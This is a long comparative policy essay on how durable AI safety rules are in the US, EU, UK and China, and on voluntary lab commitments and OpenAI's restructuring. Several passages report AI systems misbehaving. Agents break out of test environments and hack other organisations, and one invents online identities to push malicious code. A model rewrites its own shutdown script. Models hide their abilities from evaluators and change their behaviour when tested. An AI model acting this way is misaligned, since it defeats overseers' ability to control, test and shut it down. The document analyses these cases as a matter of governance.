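Divided government is likely to protect existing laws, as it protected the agencies in Lewis's data. A federal ban on state AI rules will need support from both parties, which gives Democrats a chance to demand stronger safety duties in return. Divided government protects CAISI less, because a president can reorganise an office that was not created by statute, whichever party controls Congress. But new Democratic committee chairs could demand the reports that CAISI has stopped publishing.

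New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the pending federal bills lapse. Unless Congress passes one of those bills in the last weeks of 2026, labs will be subject to another state law while there is still no federal law.

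## The EU AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute

The European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024, while Congress was still debating one, but the EU has since postponed part of the law before that part applied. Britain has no such law, but its AI Security Institute tests the leading labs' models on about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The institute has kept growing without a statute.

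### What the Act requires and who can change it

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its high-risk rules cover AI used for decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and let people oversee and override the systems.

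Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those of the frontier labs. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

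Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose amending or repealing the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the same text. In the Council, at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to vote for it. Four governments with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a repeal.

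A few EU member states can block stricter rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The three have almost half the EU's population, and with one more country they could block any tightening of those rules today.

A proposal that has not yet become law has much less protection. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI without needing a vote in Parliament or the Council.

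### Postponed before it began

By then Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the rollout, and the Trump administration had lobbied against the Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

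The amendments delayed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, did not change.

The official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act describes aims such as accuracy and human oversight in general terms, and standards turn them into criteria an engineer can check. The law presumes that a company following an approved standard has met the corresponding requirement. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks, according to the law firm Cooley.

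The missing standards also help to explain why so many veto players agreed to a delay. Even the Act's supporters had reason to fear that a chaotic start would discredit it. Having many veto players protects a law only from changes on which they disagree. Suppose a majority in Parliament scores starting on time without standards at 0, a delay at +1 and repeal at −10, while most governments score the same options at 0, +3 and +5. Both prefer a delay to starting on time, so it passes, but Parliament blocks repeal.

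Parliament and the Council did reject some of the Commission's other cuts. For example, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The final law keeps a simpler version of that requirement. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But the Commission never proposed repealing the Act, so nobody knows how firmly Parliament and the Council would have resisted repeal.

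### Sequencing or erosion?

The delay is a form of erosion, but it may still have been the right decision. Enforcing vague duties would have favoured large companies with many lawyers, and regulators in different countries might have interpreted those duties differently. The delay also did not affect the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk, which apply to the developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, received its enforcement powers on time.

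The amendments also gave the office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments clarified the office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.

The 16-month postponement, however, creates a lasting exemption for many products that companies release during those months. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the high-risk duties only if their developers substantially modify them later. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same version for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

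Another amendment weakened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand the AI they use. Companies previously had to "ensure" a level of competence, but the new wording mainly requires governments and the Commission to help them develop it.

Companies may also have learned from the postponement to wait. Those that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little over those that guessed the deadline would move. If enough companies are unprepared in late 2027, the case for another delay will look strong, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example has reason to protect a flood plain once people have built houses there.

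The Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. A second delay would therefore need another law, which is a real obstacle, though the first such law took only about seven months to pass. The sequencing argument is convincing for the frontier labs, whose duties were not delayed. It is much weaker for high-risk systems, and will fail if the EU postpones the rules for those systems again.

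### What the AI Office has done so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

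The office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the most powerful models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready.

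By September, AI agents from several labs had broken out of tests and reached computer systems outside them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). "Fully enforced" was overstated, since the Act's high-risk duties would not start for another 15 months.

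In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), probably because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the EU market. If that exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers may take effect only after some of the most dangerous work is over. So far the office has reportedly made requests and opened investigations, which are little evidence of whether it would fine a powerful American company.

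The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it has no independence from it. The Act gives the power to impose fines to the Commission itself, whose members are politicians with many other goals. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it could be tempted to treat American labs leniently in return for lower tariffs. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, and Hungary lost a court case over this requirement, but the law does not require the same of the AI Office.

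The Commission is at least somewhat insulated from national politics. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority of votes cast to dismiss the Commission. An election in one member state therefore cannot replace the Act's enforcer, whereas an American presidential election can change who enforces federal rules.

### A British institute without a statute

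Britain began by hiring experts instead of writing rules. In early 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical experts, according to AI minister Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

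The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year. The 2026 Budget added £500 million, but that money has to cover AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of local public services. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave no separate figure for the institute, so its share could be small.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus saw this as a retreat from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

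The change looks less serious for catastrophic risk. Kyle's letter also warned that danger might come from the models themselves, and the institute still studies whether people can keep control of AI systems. But a minister dropped part of the institute's remit with a speech and a letter, and a successor could drop the rest the same way.

The institute receives new models before release from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only because the companies agree to provide them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that during the institute's own tests in July, AI agents took 19 unapproved actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

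The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the labs' safeguards. After finding the problem, it stopped the tests, investigated and published the results, according to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). It was more open than the American office, which has recently been silent. But the institute was investigating itself, and more defensive leaders might have published less.

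### The missing AI bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. Within months of taking office, it agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed an AI law and said it would soon consult on one, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The bill was supposed to make the labs' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

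The government has still not introduced the bill. In May 2026 a minister answered a call to move beyond voluntary commitments by pointing to existing regulations and new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief). After the summer's incidents, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether the voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament's human rights committee called for a new law and an oversight body (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

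Ministers have instead looked for smaller changes to other laws. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said they would consider using a planned cybersecurity law to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Such a change could help hospitals and utilities prepare, but it would not require labs to submit their models for testing.

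In November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The government has no legal right to examine a model and no specific power to halt its release. Labs don't have to report incidents, or to act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. The committee also found too few controls on how labs train and use models internally, and the EU's law has much the same weakness.

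On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would seek an international agreement while leading the G20 in 2027. That day the institute warned in a published letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). But Burnham did not commit to a new AI law (Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026)).

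Time inconsistency may be part of the explanation. Labour risked little by promising a law in opposition, but passing one now could upset the labs whose cooperation and investment it wants. More charitably, ministers may not have wanted to fix rules in law while the field was changing so fast. That concern does not justify having no law at all, because a short law could give the institute a right of access and leave the details of testing open.

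### What a future government could undo

The institute has outlasted the Conservative government that founded it, one Labour prime minister and the science department it belonged to. Like Britain's Climate Change Act, it has survived mainly because successive governments wanted it. A prime minister who didn't want it could close it, cut its budget or merge it into an intelligence agency without passing a law.

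The institute's closeness to the current prime minister gives it influence but also makes it dependent on his support. In September the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute published its November letter because Burnham asked it to. A later prime minister could keep a similar letter private, whereas the Climate Change Committee has a legal duty to report to Parliament.

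The AI Security Institute's best protection at present is probably its expertise. Ministers of any party will want to know whether a new model can break into government computers, and few other public bodies can tell them. The institute's hundred specialists would also be hard to replace, but they could leave for higher salaries elsewhere even if no minister decided to close it.

A statute would help, as it did for the American agencies in Lewis's data. A later majority in Parliament could repeal it, but repeal would at least force a public debate. The statute could also require labs to provide access as a condition of selling their models in Britain.

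The institute's access to unreleased models depends on American as well as British politics, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. If a US president pressed them to stop sharing those models, the institute would have no legal right to see them. Such a right would give Britain some bargaining power, but a lab could still release its models elsewhere first.

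## AI safety rules in China

China had binding rules for chatbots almost a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. Chinese courts cannot strike such rules down, no rival party can campaign against them, and Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012. If one-party rule makes AI safety policy steadier, the effect should be visible in China.

In *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorts the country's policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. (Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI policy and tests models.) Most of the binding rules concern political content and harm to consumers, while catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents.

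### What companies have to do

The main binding rules are the generative AI measures of August 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. They cover services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", which rules out anything that encourages people to oppose the state. They must also avoid discrimination and protect personal data. A service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register it with the CAC.

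A technical standard sets out the test, in which the company asks its model at least 2,000 questions. The model has to refuse at least 95% of those on forbidden subjects, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. Escaping human control is not among the 31 risks the standard lists, so a model could pass and still resist being switched off. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, a gap that British and EU rules share.

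Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. These rules protect people from fraud and help the authorities trace rumours. The CAC enforces them, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists the video and image apps Jianying and Jimeng AI among those it sanctioned. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. One recent regulation bans AI romantic partners for minors, though Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets it as encouraging AI companions in general, within limits.

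The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has the highest legal rank of the three because the national legislature passed it, but it requires the least of AI developers. Under its AI article, the state is to support research and computing power and improve ethical rules and risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the article as a policy signal that gives developers no new duties.

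Chinese courts have started to clarify who is liable for harm caused by AI. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* explains that, under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026). According to the official commentary, developers owe more care when a system acts more autonomously. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but courts can award damages only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

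### Three frameworks in three years

Official guidance has gone much further on catastrophic risk. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version already included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

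TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, describes models that have already disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities from evaluators, and broken out of test environments into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. Yet it makes innovation and development the "first priority" and asks regulators to leave room for mistakes. It calls for research into principles on catastrophic risk that everyone could accept, which suggests that China does not yet have them.

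China's AI safety framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the framework's second version might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. A similar step followed in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

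Official opinion has been less settled than the series of frameworks implies. In late 2025, a report from CAICT, a major state think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a lab with a dangerous model can presumably choose not to take part.

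### The AI law that left the agenda

In 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced it would send a draft AI law to the legislature. Scholars began publishing their own model laws, and the cabinet listed the bill again in 2024. In 2025 the bill was no longer on the list, and the legislature's plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts, denies that the project has stalled. In essays described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argues that China needs to change many existing laws, such as road traffic rules for assisted driving, more than it needs a single new AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less flattering account, in which the government became cautious about binding rules and the CAC kept its influence by issuing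 guidance each year.

China may be reviving its plan for a national AI law. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation, and on 3 November an official at the national planning agency said the government would speed up a "foundational and comprehensive" law. But Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no such law. Britain's promised AI law stalled at about the same time. Both governments wanted investment in AI, which seems to explain the delays better than whether a country holds elections.

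### From control to growth, and partly back

China's priorities have changed at least twice since 2021 under the same leader. In 2021 and 2022, the government punished large technology companies and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Then ChatGPT appeared, the economy slowed, and Chinese labs seemed to be behind. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft generative AI measures that would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective steps to improve it.

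The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the government increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although officials also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In August 2025, the State Council set a goal for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but it set no comparable numerical target for safety. Officials will probably pay more attention to the adoption goal because it has a number, as they did with targets for railways and birth limits.

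The five-year plan for 2026–2030 has a similar balance. The party's proposals for it called for using AI throughout the economy and for better AI laws and ethical standards. Leaders' statements have been more cautious. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders, said in early 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The state security minister, Chen Yixin, then called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Part of Chen's concern was that American models could be used against Chinese infrastructure, so his call was about rivalry as well as safety.

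In October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the controls would prohibit exports of tools for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software vulnerabilities. If adopted, the list would be one of China's first binding rules aimed at a severe danger from advanced AI, though it would protect foreigners only as a side effect of controlling trade.

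China has also made international commitments. In 2025 it published a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. On 6 November 2026 the legislature ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A treaty is harder to abandon quietly than guidance, but membership does not by itself restrain any Chinese lab.

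China has avoided the American risk of a party hostile to AI safety rules taking power, but its leaders still changed their minds about the rules when the economy and the competition with American labs changed.

### What the labs promise

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar domestic promises, including one to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

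DeepSeek published a much more specific policy on 3 December 2026, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like many Chinese labs, DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The download does not include the safety filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, so the company promises to test models without those filters before releasing their weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that a model approved for DeepSeek's online service will need separate approval for download.

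DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three levels for each danger (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A level 1 model is less capable than the best open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek can release it after ordinary safety tests. A level 2 model matches or beats that open-weight model, and a level 3 model matches the best closed models. An internal ethics committee must approve releasing the weights of any model at level 2 or above. At level 3, the tests must also show a clear safety margin.

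These levels depend on what rivals have released. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 70 on a test of cyberattack skills when the best open-weight model scores 65, so the committee has to approve its release. If a competitor publishes a model that scores 75 the following week, DeepSeek's model drops to level 1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek has a reasonable argument, because withholding a model achieves little once attackers can download a better one. But if every lab reasons the same way, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

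The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts. Liu doubts that companies will strictly keep self-imposed commitments once safety conflicts with profit.

In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety. It said the model rivalled one of Anthropic's best at cyber defence. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. The weights were public by late October. Two months may be enough for defenders to fix some vulnerabilities, but a lab cannot withdraw weights once they are public.

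### What evaluators find

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that in tests, one of DeepSeek's models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% without them. People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for open release.

Other results are also worrying. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Concordia AI regularly tests leading Chinese and foreign models. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by May, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's measures of risk had risen severalfold. It launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so a change of method may explain part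 of the increase.

Open weights make this kind of checking easier. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese model, test it and publish the results, which is impossible with most American labs' closed models. Outsiders cannot see how a lab behaves before release. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their test results, and the government has not proposed independent monitors inside labs. If DeepSeek's committee approved a model with little scrutiny, or officials privately told a lab to wait, the public might never find out.

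### Can the party bind itself?

The best argument for central control is that it is fast and reaches every company. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had binding rules in force within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, and no Chinese lab could respond by funding a rival party or suing to overturn them. Schaefer also sees patience in China's approach, arguing in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases make sense as part of a decade-long contest over who supplies the developing world with AI and who sets the global rules. On this view, a government that expects to be in power in ten years can accept a delay of a few months.

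China's controls on political content support part of that argument. The party has kept them through every change of priority since 2021, even though they cost Chinese companies money and make their products less useful. But censorship protects the party immediately, so leaders are never tempted to give it up for a short-term gain. A promise to prevent a catastrophe years from now is much harder to keep, and China has not yet made a binding one.

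The opposing argument is that rules nobody outside the leadership can challenge may change as quickly as the leadership changes its mind. The proposed AI law left the legislature's agenda without a vote or a public explanation. British campaigners could take ministers to court over an inadequate climate plan, but Chinese citizens have no comparable way to make the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) act on its own framework. The legislature could also pass or weaken an AI law as abruptly as it raised the retirement age.

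Political control also affects who can warn about AI risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's political goals come first and seriously constrain companies and scientists. Some criticism is possible, since Concordia AI published embarrassing results about China's best-known lab. But criticising a model is safer than criticising the regulator that allowed its release, and a lasting safety policy needs people who can do both.

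Open-weight models are likely to be the next test of China's AI safety rules. In July, analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that Beijing might soon have to change its approach as these models caught up with the best closed ones. Restricting them would take away much of Chinese labs' influence abroad in order to prevent attacks that may never happen.

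## Voluntary promises and the restructuring of OpenAI

DeepSeek wrote its own release policy and can change it, as most AI companies can with their safety promises. American labs have been making such promises since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep them. OpenAI went further than most by putting its business under the legal control of a charity so that investors could not overrule its mission.

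### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have experts try to make their models misbehave before release, to reward outsiders who find flaws, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

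Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they score the software company Palantir at zero in the text and at 100% in a table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues accept that the scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a lab with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some scores are also too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, and Meta got credit for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators. So 53% is closer to the share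 of promises that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents, about 17 months after the first of them signed, than to the share that companies kept.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Every company described what its models could do, for instance, but companies do that anyway to sell their models. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance, whereas the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 at least calls for an independent auditor.

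Better disclosure may not be enough for the most capable models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A lab could therefore publish its test results honestly and still mislead itself and others.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments, which Zhipu and 15 other companies signed in May 2024, were more specific. Each company agreed to set out, in a safety framework due by February 2025, the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

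METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16, including xAI, which had published only a draft. That month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which it published weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied. The companies had a mixed record on publishing documents, the easiest part of the commitment. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn about models that a lab has not released.

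Independent graders have also given AI companies low marks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published an expert panel's grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people. These grades also rely heavily on what companies publish.

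### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity registered in Delaware. Its board of directors had full legal control, and the donors, who included Elon Musk, owned no shares. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's early tax filings described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 OpenAI published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

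By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. They created a company under the charity and sold stakes in it, but capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to a total of about $13 billion.

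The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, and investors had no vote. But OpenAI now depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and employees held stakes that would be worth more if the company grew. Microsoft and the employees now had the means to resist the board, even though its legal power had not changed.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so without anyone else's approval. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and a mass departure would have ruined that deal.

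Altman returned within five days. Three of the directors who had fired him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year. Adam D'Angelo is the only director from that time who is still on the board, according to Inside Philanthropy.

The directors had the same legal powers at the end of the crisis as at the start, but using them would have left the charity controlling a company with almost no staff. Investors support central banks by punishing governments that attack them, whereas at OpenAI the people with the most to lose financially sided with the chief executive.

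The episode was an imperfect test of whether a charity can enforce safety, though. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors also gave the public almost no explanation. Germany's central bank won its dispute with the finance minister in 1997 by arguing its case openly, and OpenAI's board might have gained more support by doing the same.

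### The promise of 20% of computing power

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. He and Jan Leike also led a team trying to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to the promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

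OpenAI's promise to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had in 2023 was vague from the start. If the company's supply grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI also published no accounts of who used the computing power. Its managers decided each week how to divide computers between safety research and products, and the researchers could not appeal to anyone outside the company. After Sam Altman's failed dismissal, they had no ally on the board either.

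### Investors ask for a conversion

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank later promised up to $40 billion, but could halve that if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025. The charity's board still had the legal power to refuse, but doing so could cost OpenAI billions of dollars in funding.

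OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The charity that controlled the business would have lost that control under the original plan, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control.

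The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

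The conversion also removed the profit caps. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out $5 trillion. The charity would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, but a 26% share gives it $1.3 trillion. If the company paid out only $500 billion, investors could have taken all of it under the caps, and the charity now gets $130 billion. The foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the case the caps were for. (It also holds rights to further shares, which would reduce that loss.)

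### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the conversion in return for a long list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the foundation's main rights:

- The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them.
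- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that can vote for directors.

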